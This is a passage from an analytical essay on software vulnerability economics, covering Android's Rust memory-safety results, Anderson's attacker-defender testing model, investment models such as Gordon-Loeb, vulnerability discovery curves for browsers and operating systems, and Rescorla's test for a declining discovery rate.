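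Other kinds of vulnerability did not decline in the same way. The published shares imply that there were roughly 70 in 2019, 150 in 2022 and 115 in 2024. People looking for flaws may have turned to the kinds that remained, or Google may have added more code prone to them. These other flaws are usually less dangerous, so the total count understates how much security improved. According to Google, memory-safety flaws were only 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's 2022 bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones.

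Memory-safety vulnerabilities are far rarer in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++. By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow caught before public release. Vander Stoep estimates the density at 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had less time to search the newer code. One flaw is also too few to give a reliable rate, but even with five, the density would be a thousandth of the C and C++ figure.

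These are again a vendor's own figures, and Google made other improvements over the same years, including more fuzzing and a memory allocator that blocks some attacks. Google concedes that the correlation with programming language does not prove causation, but points out that other projects adopted the same testing tools without a comparable change in the kinds of vulnerability they had.

Rust's rules also give a reason to expect the result before anyone searches for flaws, because they apply to every input, whereas a clean result from fuzzing covers only the inputs the fuzzer tried. The guarantee is weaker in the roughly 4% of Android's Rust that is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the checks themselves. The near-miss of 2025 came from such code. The rules also do not prevent a programmer from giving the wrong user permission to read a file. A vendor has to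 define a class of flaw precisely before it can exclude it, which is difficult for most of the behaviour that developers want to keep out of language models.

### Releasing early and patching later

A vendor that knows how to prevent flaws may still find it more profitable to release a buggy product and repair it later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of this choice. Its main premise is that a patch, like the software itself, costs almost nothing to copy, so the vendor pays about the same however many customers install it. According to the published version, this gives vendors an incentive to release earlier, with more bugs, when the market is larger.

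A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each customer gains $10 from getting a product a month early and loses $4 to the extra bugs before a patch arrives, and the patch costs $600,000 to develop. Each customer gains $6 on net, so early release is worthwhile if there are more than 100,000 customers. With a million customers, it creates $5.4 million of value after the cost of the patch, and the vendor can collect some of that through the price.

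In Arora and colleagues' model, a buggy release is not necessarily bad for customers. A monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. In a market with two firms, the one that offers customers greater value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and invests more in patching.

The model fits security flaws less well than ordinary bugs. A large market attracts more attackers, so the $4 loss could grow with the number of customers, and break-ins also harm people who never bought the product. Patches also create work for customers, since companies have to test and install them.

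The little evidence on the model's main prediction comes mostly from video games, which console makers once sold with no means of updating them. Brian Greenstone, president of the game developer Pangea Software, said in GamesBeat's *Patch society* that updates let developers be less "paranoid about unknown bugs", when before they had only one chance to get a game right. Kotaku found that 24 of about 70 big-budget console games from 2014 received significant updates within a day of release. The model would predict this, but some of those updates only added content, and neither source compares the number of bugs before and after patching became possible.

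Microsoft is a difficult case for the model. It had an enormous market and could issue patches cheaply, yet after 2002 it did much more work before release. Lipner and Howard write that the benefits, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweighed the costs. This would fit the model if customers had become less willing to put up with flaws, but one company's decision is only a weak test of the model.

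The incentive may differ again when the vendor runs the software on its own servers, as developers do with hosted AI models. *Patching the Cloud* points out that such a vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects, which ought to make it more careful. But the vendor can also fix the product for every customer at once, which makes early release less risky.

The model also assumes that higher quality before release takes more time, which is not always true of prevention. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of Android programmers. The Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and programmers had to withdraw the medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. In such cases, a vendor that wants to release quickly also has reason to choose the safer method.

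## Why one flaw can be enough for an attacker

Halving the number of flaws in a product may do little to stop an attacker who needs only one. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates this with two imaginary testers. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to find the flaws before Paddy does. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, and gets 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson concludes that Paddy still has the advantage.

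### A million rare flaws

In a simpler version that Anderson gave later, a system has a million flaws, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours on average. The failure rates add up, so the whole system fails about once every 1,000 hours. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours will find one flaw on average, and has a 63% chance (1 − exp(−1)) of finding at least one.

Now suppose a defender tests the system for a million hours, a thousand times as long as the attacker. The defender finds about 1,000 flaws, but that is only 0.1% of the total, so there is a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. Even if the defender fixes all 1,000 before the attacker starts, the attacker still has a 63% chance of success. To reduce that to 1%, the defender would have to remove 99% of the flaws, which would take about 4.6 billion hours, or a year's work for 2.3 million people.

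Brian does ten times as much testing as this defender, so in a year he finds about 10,000 flaws and has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. (Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, both ten times too high.) After ten years, Paddy has found about ten flaws and Brian roughly a tenth of the total, so Paddy almost certainly has found at least one that Brian has not. Anderson adds that by then Microsoft would have stopped reading Brian's reports, which would number about 27 a day even at the corrected rate.

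In Anderson's example, the attacker, Paddy, benefits because the software has so many flaws that he and the defender, Brian, are unlikely to find the same ones. Anderson points out that if flaws are scattered at random, no part of the code is a better place to search than any other, so Paddy would gain nothing by concentrating on one part. In this respect he differs from the Wild West bandits to whom Anderson also compares attackers, who could gather to rob any one bank while the sheriff's men had to guard them all.

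Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. One is that perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 times as many hours, but he could recruit 100 volunteers or trade flaws with other attackers, and Brian would be no more likely than before to have found any given flaw. Another is that a single fix might remove many flaws at once, as a new compiler might do for one type of buffer overflow. But if that removed half the flaws, Paddy would only need twice as long. Memory-safety flaws made up about three-quarters of the total in Android in 2019, and removing all of them would have made an attacker's search only about four times as long if all flaws were equally hard to find.

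The third option is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its flaws. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so drive developers away.

### When the advantage disappears

A small critical part helps because the attacker's advantage depends on both the number of flaws and how often the system fails. In every row of the table below, the system initially fails once every 1,000 hours. The defender tests it for a million hours and fixes every flaw it finds, and then the attacker tests it for 1,000 hours.

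| Flaws at the start | Average time to find a given flaw | Flaws the defender fixes | Attacker's chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion hours | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 million hours | 952 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1 million hours | 632 | 31% |
| 100 | 100,000 hours | 100 | 0.005% |

The attacker's advantage disappears when the defender's total hours are well above the average time it takes to find a given flaw. With 100 flaws, the defender has ten times that average, so the defender almost certainly fixes them all.

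Anderson calls the million-flaw case extreme, and it is, partly because all the flaws are equally rare. Under the K/t law, where the rates vary widely, a product with K = 10 that the defender has tested for a million hours fails once in 100,000 hours, so an attacker with 1,000 hours has only a 1% chance of finding a flaw. The attacker still has an advantage, since about a tenth of the defender's hours would probably be enough to find one. But doubling the defender's total testing doubles the time the attacker has to search, whereas in the million-flaw case it makes almost no difference.

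The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. Suppose instead that everyone runs the same tests in the same order, and the tests expose a new flaw every 1,000 hours. After a million hours, the defender has fixed the first 1,000 flaws. An attacker who starts from the beginning will find nothing for a million hours, even if hundreds of thousands of flaws remain. The attacker could avoid this delay by learning where the defender stopped and starting there.

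Real searchers fall somewhere between these extremes, so it matters how often two of them find the same flaw. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) judged that the best evidence available at the time suggested little overlap, but not conclusively.

When flaws resemble one another, one idea can expose many of them, which helps whichever side acts on it first. Anderson suggests that attackers may have benefited at first from the many similar buffer overflows in operating systems, because they could write one program to send a system many unsuitable inputs. Defenders then developed compilers and analysis tools against such flaws. They did less well with the cryptographic processors that protect the PINs of bank cards. For some 20 years, few people outside the payment industry had paid these processors any attention. After researchers published the first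 attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and Anderson considered the technology largely ineffective.

Time spent searching for flaws helps defenders only if the finder reports them. Anderson imagines a US intelligence agency that discovers a way into Windows 2000. It can protect 250 million Americans by telling Microsoft, or keep quiet and spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. A smaller country has even more reason to keep quiet, since it has fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to attack. Some of the work that looks defensive, like Brian's, may therefore help attackers like Paddy.

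### How much effort each side should make

Anderson's example treats each side's effort as fixed. Other models address how much effort people would choose to make, or what happens when both sides make more.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares three ways in which the efforts of people defending a system together might combine. In the *total-effort* case, reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, as the strength of a city's wall depends on the combined work of its builders. In the *weakest-link* case, it depends on the smallest effort, as when an enemy climbs the wall at its lowest point. In the *best-shot* case, it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

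Each defender weighs the value of a working system against the effort required. With total effort or best shot, the defender with the most to gain relative to that effort does all the work, and the others free-ride. With a weakest link, the defender with the least to gain relative to the effort sets the level for everyone, since nobody benefits from doing more than that defender does. If the effort is harder for some defenders than for others, adding more defenders tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

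The work of many testers adds up, but an attacker can get in through a flaw in any one component. If each of 100 components independently has a 99% chance of containing no exploitable flaw, the chance that all 100 are safe is about 37%.

Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort subtracts from the defender's. He concludes that the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what is at stake. The attacker cannot choose where to strike, so the model leaves out the advantage of needing only one flaw. The conclusion also may not hold, because Varian assumes that defensive effort has diminishing returns. Each extra unit of attack cancels a unit of defense, and so does more damage than the last. An attacker might therefore find a large attack worthwhile even if a small one is not.

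Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm does nothing more, and let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The firm then expects to lose vL. If spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), the net benefit is

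[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

Each extra dollar of protection achieves less than the last, so a firm should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two families of formulas for how spending reduces the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best investment is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without it. In one of their examples, a firm expects to lose $400,000 because any attack would succeed, and spending z dollars divides that expected loss by 1 + z/100,000. The firm does best to spend $100,000, even though an attack would still have a 50% chance of success.

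In Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm may do best to spend nothing on it. With one set of numbers, investing is worthwhile only if the vulnerability v is between roughly 10% and 70%. If attackers have an overwhelming advantage, a firm may be better off protecting something else.

The 37% limit depends on the formulas. If protection improved in proportion to spending until $390,000 eliminated the risk of losing $400,000, the firm should spend the full $390,000. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and treat the chance of an attack as fixed, however well the firm defends itself. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) replaces this fixed threat with an attacker who also decides how to invest. The defender should then generally spend substantially more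 than Gordon and Loeb recommend, and the best amount can jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

In each round of Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's *iterated weakest link* model, the defender decides which of several threats to guard against, and the attacker exploits the cheapest one left open. Only the attacker knows what each attack costs.

This uncertainty can make it sensible to wait for an attack and learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has ten possible ways in, each costing $1 million to close, and only two are cheap enough for an attacker to bother with. A defender who cannot tell which two would have to pay $10 million to close all ten. Waiting costs $2 million in repairs plus the damage from two break-ins, so it is cheaper if each break-in does less than $4 million of damage. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds pre-release security work to the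 model. This work raises the attacker's costs and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the weak points are.

### When both sides search harder

If attackers and defenders both double their efforts, it is not obvious who benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe model this for zero-days, which they define as flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws in the system. They measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average, and write A for the attacker's effort and D for the defender's:

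expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

The number of zero-days an attacker has is the number of flaws it has found multiplied by the share of them that the defender has missed. If both sides make the same effort, this number rises until each has found half the flaws, then falls to zero as they find the rest. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacking army can break through gaps in a thinly held line until the defender has enough troops to leave no gaps.

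The expected number of zero-days is misleading if the attacker needs only one. The table below applies the model to a system with ten flaws, assuming that each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws, drawn at random.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
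| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

If the software has ten flaws, the attacker is as likely to have a zero-day when each side has found nine of them as when each has found one. The defender has to find all ten to be safe.

Finding the last flaw is harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until none are left. If random testing takes 1,000 hours on average to find a given flaw, a defender needs about 4,600 hours for a 99% chance of finding it. With ten such flaws, the same amount of testing still leaves about a 10% chance of missing at least one. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for diminishing returns does not change the basic pattern. They also assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, but the defender of a growing product has to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

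In this model, better search tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides. The tools would help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favour defenders. They consider the short-term effect ambiguous.

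### Layered defence

A flaw in one program may not be enough to get Paddy the list of informers, although we have so far counted finding one as winning. He might also have to gain control of the machine, move from there to the computer that holds the list, and copy the list out. He has to avoid detection at every step, because security staff need to notice him only once.

If an intrusion takes five steps and each carries a 20% chance of detection, an attacker completes it unnoticed about 33% of the time. With ten steps, that falls to about 11%. The 20% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the chance of detection at each step is independent of the others. That may not hold, because a single stolen administrator's password might get the attacker through several steps.

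Detection also has to have consequences. If Paddy can start again after each failure, three attempts raise his chance of success from 33% to 70%. Detection helps much more if the army arrests him, or if Brian can see which flaw he used and get it fixed. Staff also have to pick out the real alarms from the false ones. A monitor that checks a million harmless events a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false alarms.

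Layers can also force an attacker to find more than one flaw. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can get past the layers one at a time. Suppose each of three layers independently stops 99% of attempts. If Paddy can practise on each layer separately, he needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total. If he has to get through all three at once and cannot tell which one stopped him, he needs about a million. Extra layers add nothing in Varian's best-shot case, because anyone who can climb the highest wall can climb the others.

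Attackers also do much of their searching for flaws where defenders cannot see it. Paddy can buy a copy of Windows and test it at home, so the army cannot detect him until he uses what he has found. A developer that hosts an AI model can watch for repeated attempts to get round its safeguards, but it cannot see attempts on an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

### Which systems favour the attacker

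A general-purpose operating system has most of the features that favour an attacker. It contains many rare flaws, and each release adds more. Anyone can search a copy in private. A criminal who wants to infect home computers may need very few steps. With the Windows cursor flaw, the victim only had to visit a web page. Home users also rarely have security staff watching for intruders.

A small program that runs only on a monitored server is much easier to defend, because testers can hope to find nearly all its flaws and attackers have to experiment where the defender can see them. But small size does not help if nobody tests the program, and specialised products may go years without serious attention, as the banks' cryptographic processors did.

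The answer also depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. An online shop may reasonably accept an occasional break-in and fix the flaw afterwards. The army cannot do the same with its list of informers, because a patch would not make the names secret again.

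## Models of how vulnerabilities are found after release

An attacker who needs only one flaw benefits if people keep finding new ones in a product for years. A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for how many vulnerabilities people will have found by a given time after release. Researchers fit the formula to the discoveries recorded so far, then extend the curve to forecast later ones. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007) notes that vendors could use these forecasts to schedule programmers to write patches, and customers could use them to estimate how often they will have to install them.

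The models are also relevant to premise 4, that finding and fixing flaws does not soon exhaust the supply. Some of the curves approach a fixed total and others rise forever, so if one model clearly fit the data best, that would be evidence about depletion.

### The main formulas

In the table, t is the time since release. The other letters are constants that researchers fit separately for each model, so the A in one row is unrelated to the A in another.

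| Model | Vulnerabilities found by time t | Rate of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | At + B | Constant |
| Anderson's thermodynamic | (k/γ)·ln(t) + C | Falls as 1/t |
| Rescorla's exponential | N·(1 − exp(−λt)) | Falls by the same percentage each month |
| Rescorla's quadratic | At²/2 + Bt | Rises or falls by the same amount each month |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | B/(BC·exp(−ABt) + 1) | Rises, then falls |

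The linear model suits a product with a steady number of searchers and so many flaws that removing a few makes no noticeable difference.

The thermodynamic model is the K/t law applied to vulnerabilities, with γ added because outside testers find flaws more slowly than the vendor's own staff. Anderson measured t by the amount of testing. In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, Alhazmi and Malaiya used calendar time instead, which is equivalent only if people search the same amount every month.

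For the exponential model, Rescorla assumed that every remaining vulnerability is equally likely to be the next one found. The rate of discovery is then the number left multiplied by a constant, λ. If a product starts with 100 vulnerabilities and λ is 0.5 per year, people find about 39 in the first year, 24 in the second and 14 in the third. Rescorla wanted to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities, which is finite only if the rate falls, and this was the simplest model with a falling rate.

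Rescorla's quadratic model has less theory behind it. He fitted a straight line to the rate of discovery to see whether it was rising or falling, and adding up the rates over time gives a quadratic curve for the total number found. If the line slopes downward, it eventually drops below zero, which a discovery rate cannot do, so the formula can hold only for a limited time.

Alhazmi and Malaiya based their logistic model on the idea that an operating system attracts more attention as its user base grows, and loses it when a newer version appears. Writing Ω for the number of vulnerabilities found so far, they set

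rate of discovery = A·Ω·(B − Ω)

The factor B − Ω shrinks as fewer vulnerabilities remain to be found. The factor Ω increases over time and represents the growing user base, although the formula includes no data on users. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve with three phases. In the learning phase, the product has few users and searchers are still getting to know it, so discoveries are slow but accelerating. In the linear phase, the product is popular and discoveries arrive at a roughly steady rate. In the saturation phase, users move to a newer version and discoveries slow down.

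### The logistic curve for Firefox 3.0

Nguyen and Massacci fitted the logistic model to the first 30 months of vulnerabilities in version 3.0 of the Firefox browser, and obtained B = 183, C = 0.078 and A = 0.001 per month. BC is then 14.27 and AB is 0.183, so the number found after 12 months is 183/(14.27·exp(−2.196) + 1), or about 71. The same calculation for other months gives these values:

| Months since release | Vulnerabilities found | New vulnerabilities per month |
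|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 37 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 71 | 7.9 |
| 22 | 146 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 173 | 1.8 |

The rate peaks at AB²/4, or 8.4 a month, halfway through the fifteenth month. Alhazmi and Malaiya give the length of the middle phase as 2.63/AB, which is about 14 months here. The learning phase therefore lasts until about month 7, and saturation begins at about month 22.

The curve starts at 12 vulnerabilities in month 0 partly because of the formula. If Ω were zero at release, the discovery rate would also be zero, and Ω would stay at zero. The curve therefore has to start above zero even if a product has no known vulnerabilities on its first day.

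By month 30, the curve is ten short of its ceiling of 183. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute saturation to waning attention as well as fewer remaining vulnerabilities, so the ceiling, B, is the number that people will eventually find, which may be far below the number in the code. The logistic did less well on older versions. At the same age, its fit to Firefox 2.0 was inconclusive, and Nguyen and Massacci could reject it for Firefox 1.0.

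### An independent test on browsers

Alhazmi and Malaiya tested the models on Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2. Only the logistic model passed a statistical test on all three, and the thermodynamic model failed on all three. But the logistic model was their own, and they measured how well each curve fit past data, which a flexible curve can do well and still forecast badly.

Nguyen and Massacci ran a more demanding test with eight models: the five above, the logarithmic Poisson model (which resembles Anderson's), and two others that can produce S-shaped curves. Their data covered 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. Starting six months after each release, they refitted every model each month as new data came in, which produced 32,504 curves.

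They judged each curve with a chi-squared test, which measures the gap between the curve and the data. Its p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the model were correct. They called a fit good if the p-value was at least 0.80, rejected it below 0.05 and called it inconclusive in between. A model got one point for a good fit and half a point for an inconclusive one, and they rejected models that averaged less than 0.5. This threshold is low, since a model could reach it with only inconclusive fits. In one calculation, the logistic model had 1,526 good fits and 1,463 inconclusive ones out of 3,895, for an average of 0.58. The p-values are also only a rough guide, because the test requires independent data points and each month's cumulative total includes all the earlier ones.

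To test forecasts, Nguyen and Massacci fitted a curve to the data up to a given month, left it unchanged and compared it with what people found later. The results depended heavily on the age of the release:

- The thermodynamic and quadratic models described the data so poorly that Nguyen and Massacci rejected them outright.
- In the first year after release, the straight line gave the best forecasts for the next three, six and twelve months, though at twelve months it only just reached the threshold.
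- From the second year to the end of the third, the logistic was best, and the other two S-shaped models may also have been adequate.
- After three years, every model deteriorated, and by about the fourth year none was good enough.
- No model could forecast two years ahead at any age they tested.

Nguyen and Massacci attribute the straight line's success to people finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate in a browser's first year. The line may also succeed because it doesn't require estimating a ceiling, which an S-shaped model must do from data collected before the curve has begun to flatten. After seven months of Firefox 3.0, a ceiling of 500 might have fitted almost as well as 183, but the two would have given very different forecasts for the following year.

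The linear model's success suggests that browsers have a short learning phase, which Alhazmi and Malaiya had allowed for in products that users adopt quickly. Its success also means that the logistic model becomes the best choice only after many releases have gone out of use, since most browser releases at the time of the study lasted less than a year.

Nguyen and Massacci took the failure of the thermodynamic model as the first evidence that security and reliability follow different laws. That seems premature, because they too used calendar time. The K/t law gives a straight line against calendar time if total hours of use double every year. Their result counts against the K/t law only if search effort was constant, which was never very plausible for a new browser.

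The logarithmic Poisson model supports this more cautious reading. Its formula, β₀·ln(1 + β₁t), is almost the same as Anderson's when β₁t is large, yet it may have been adequate in the first year. The curve is nearly straight when β₁ is small, and β₁ was about 0.0003 per month in Alhazmi and Malaiya's fit to Windows XP, so the model was practically a straight line over the 41 months of data.

### What to count

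Before fitting a model to vulnerability counts, researchers have to decide what counts as one vulnerability. In *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2012) describe a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that appears as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database. They therefore tested the models on several definitions, and found that database entries confirmed by a vendor's advisory gave more stable results than the full set of database entries.

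The models treat every discovery as independent of the rest, but finding one flaw can lead people to similar ones. If a programmer copies a faulty line to another part of the program, Ozment counts two vulnerabilities, since each copy needs fixing, but whoever finds one will probably look for the other. When somebody discovers a new type of flaw, searchers may find many examples in quick succession. Ozment cites a study of five server programs in which discoveries of some types of vulnerability were independent and others were not. He suggests that modellers could count acts of detection instead of vulnerabilities, so that a person who finds ten copies of one mistake adds one to the total. That would improve the statistics, but a vendor planning fixes would still need to count all ten copies.

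What counts as one product is also unclear. Some researchers combined all versions of a browser or web server into a single record. But each version of Firefox may differ from the previous one in 30% or more of its code. Nguyen and Massacci show that the combined record of versions 1.0 and 1.5 has a trend that neither version has alone. Ozment points out that even a single version changes as the vendor issues patches and service packs. The models assume fixed code, so they cannot separate old vulnerabilities from those that programmers have added since release.

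The most serious gap in the data is the lack of any record of the effort spent searching. If two people search for a week and find one vulnerability, that should count as two weeks of work, and more if one of them is an expert. No public database that Ozment knew of recorded this. Alhazmi and Malaiya had proposed using the number of users as a substitute for effort, but Ozment saw no evidence that the share of users who look for vulnerabilities stays constant. Databases also tend to record when somebody reported a vulnerability, which may be long after its discovery.

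Sorrentino and colleagues avoided this problem by logging their own hours, but outsiders who search a downloaded browser leave no such log. The team's model outperformed a standard curve, the logistic.

### The honeymoon effect

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues studied the period just after release, when a product has the most unpatched flaws. They examined 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. They counted only vulnerabilities for which someone had demonstrated a working attack.

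If the easiest vulnerabilities are found first, the wait for the first should usually be shorter than the wait between the first and the second. Rescorla's exponential model assumes all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find, so it predicts almost no difference. With 100 vulnerabilities, the first wait should be longer than the second in 49.7% of releases. In a model where the discovery rate falls more steeply, that percentage should be lower.

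Clark and colleagues found that the wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the gap between the first and second in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. They call this the honeymoon effect. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days, and the median ratio of that wait to the next gap was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases alone. A share this far above 50% would almost never arise by chance if the releases were independent, but they were not, since many were minor versions of the same product with much of the same code. The share also varied by year, from 71% of releases in 2002 to 49% in 2004.

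Clark and colleagues then checked whether the first vulnerability found in each release also affected earlier versions, and in 77% of cases it did. These flaws had gone unnoticed for at least one version, so they could hardly have been the easiest to find. This is less surprising if most of the code in a new release is old, but it still goes against the idea that the first discoveries are the obvious mistakes in a new product.

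Reused code also shortened the honeymoon. The median ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was inherited. Clark and colleagues infer that searchers need time to become familiar with a product, and so find flaws sooner in code they already know. Other possible causes they mention are that a second flaw may resemble the first, that tools built to find one may help to find another, and that news of the first may attract more searchers. The growing user base in Alhazmi and Malaiya's model would have a similar effect, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

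The honeymoon is therefore strong evidence against models in which discoveries are most frequent on the day of release and decline from there. It doesn't refute the idea that easy flaws take less work to find than hard ones. Skilled searchers may still find flaws roughly in order of difficulty, but the total hours they spend searching may rise quickly enough in the first months to hide the pattern.

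Some of the figures should be treated with caution. Clark and colleagues report an overall median ratio of 1.54, but medians of 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source ones. An overall median should normally lie between those of its parts. The two groups add up to 679 releases rather than 700, but that difference seems too small to explain the discrepancy. The honeymoon also disappears at the median if one includes releases that shipped with a vulnerability already disclosed in an earlier version. The median ratio then falls to 1.0 and the median wait to 83 days. Attackers can use these known flaws on the day of release, however long it takes them to find new ones.

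### How far ahead the models can see

The models are most useful for forecasting the number of reports over the next few months. If people have found 48 vulnerabilities in a browser during its first eight months, a straight line predicts 18 more in the next three. That may be good enough for a vendor planning its patching work. The forecast doesn't distinguish trivial vulnerabilities from dangerous ones, and it excludes any that finders keep secret. It also depends on the amount and kind of searching staying much the same, as Ozment stresses. A new search tool or a sudden rise in public interest could quickly make it worthless.

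Estimates of the total number of vulnerabilities are much less reliable. Those for Windows XP, for example, differ widely. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted their curves when XP had 88 known vulnerabilities. Singh, Bhatt and colleagues later used a record running to 2017 in *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software*, and fitted one model to XP alone and another to XP and Vista together.

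| Model | Estimated total for Windows XP |
|---|---|
| Alhazmi and Malaiya, logistic | 108 |
| Alhazmi and Malaiya, exponential | 5,629 |
| Singh and colleagues, XP alone | 456 |
| Singh and colleagues, XP with Vista | 5,022 |

Both of Alhazmi and Malaiya's curves passed their statistical test, although one implied that people had already found most of the vulnerabilities and the other that they had found fewer than 2%. Singh and colleagues' record lists 834 vulnerabilities, so the two lower estimates were far too low. The higher estimates are not necessarily more accurate. Alhazmi and Malaiya's exponential model gave a total of about 5,630 for each of their three operating systems, which suggests that the data hardly affected it.

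Many vulnerabilities in XP may remain undiscovered, as Singh and colleagues infer from their figure of 5,022, but their model is weak evidence for this. In the model, Vista's influence accounts for about 66 of XP's discoveries in 2012, while their data list only 31 vulnerabilities in XP that year. The curve nevertheless fits the cumulative record very closely, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

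A curve that flattens is equally hard to interpret, because the count of discoveries looks the same whether few findable flaws remain or searchers have lost interest. The flattening may also be temporary. In 2012, Nguyen and Massacci found that discoveries in long-lived browsers can level off and then climb again, probably because newer versions inherit much of the old code.

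## Whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs out

In 2014 Americans were debating whether their intelligence agencies should report the vulnerabilities they find or keep them for spying. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argued that the answer depends on how many vulnerabilities software contains. If they are sparse, each fix removes a flaw that a criminal or another country might well have found. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find barely hinders anyone else. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, made the same point with numbers. Removing one flaw from a product with six is a real improvement, but removing one from a product with 6,000 makes no detectable difference.

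Security experts disagree about whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs out. Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so removing the easy ones still helped. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more left to find. It quotes the opposing view of Geer, who thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough to corner the world market in them and wanted the US government to do so. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as OpenSSL and Chrome, so fixing them makes those programs safer, but that the world contains an enormous amount of other code, and programmers keep adding to it.

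One way to test these opinions is to follow a fixed body of code for several years. If its flaws are sparse, people should find fewer each year as programmers remove them.

### Rescorla's search for a decline

Rescorla did this with ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. He chose one version of each of four operating systems and counted the vulnerabilities people found in each quarter after that version's release. In total, Windows NT 4.0 had 111, Solaris 2.5.1 had 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 had 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 had 39.

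Rescorla also looked at vulnerabilities across all programs. ICAT did not record when each vulnerability was introduced, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. After cleaning the data, he had 1,391 vulnerabilities. Pooling them all would have exaggerated any decline, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old flaw. He therefore grouped them into cohorts by year of introduction, from 1997 to 2000, and followed each separately.

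He then fitted a straight line to each set of quarterly counts. In the table, a slope of −0.31 means that people found, on average, 0.31 fewer vulnerabilities each quarter than in the one before. A low p-value suggests a real trend rather than a constant rate.

| Vulnerabilities | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| In Windows NT 4.0 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| In Solaris 2.5.1 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| In FreeBSD 4.0 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
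| In Red Hat Linux 7.0 | −0.63 | 0.17 |
| Introduced in 1997 | −0.11 | 0.31 |
| Introduced in 1998 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| Introduced in 1999 | −1.25 | below 0.01 |
| Introduced in 2000 | −1.04 | 0.06 |

The rate of discovery declined clearly only for the 1999 cohort. Rescorla also used the Laplace test, which checks whether discoveries cluster towards the start or the end of a period. For the four programs, he found a significant decline only at the very end of each record, where he did not trust the data. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

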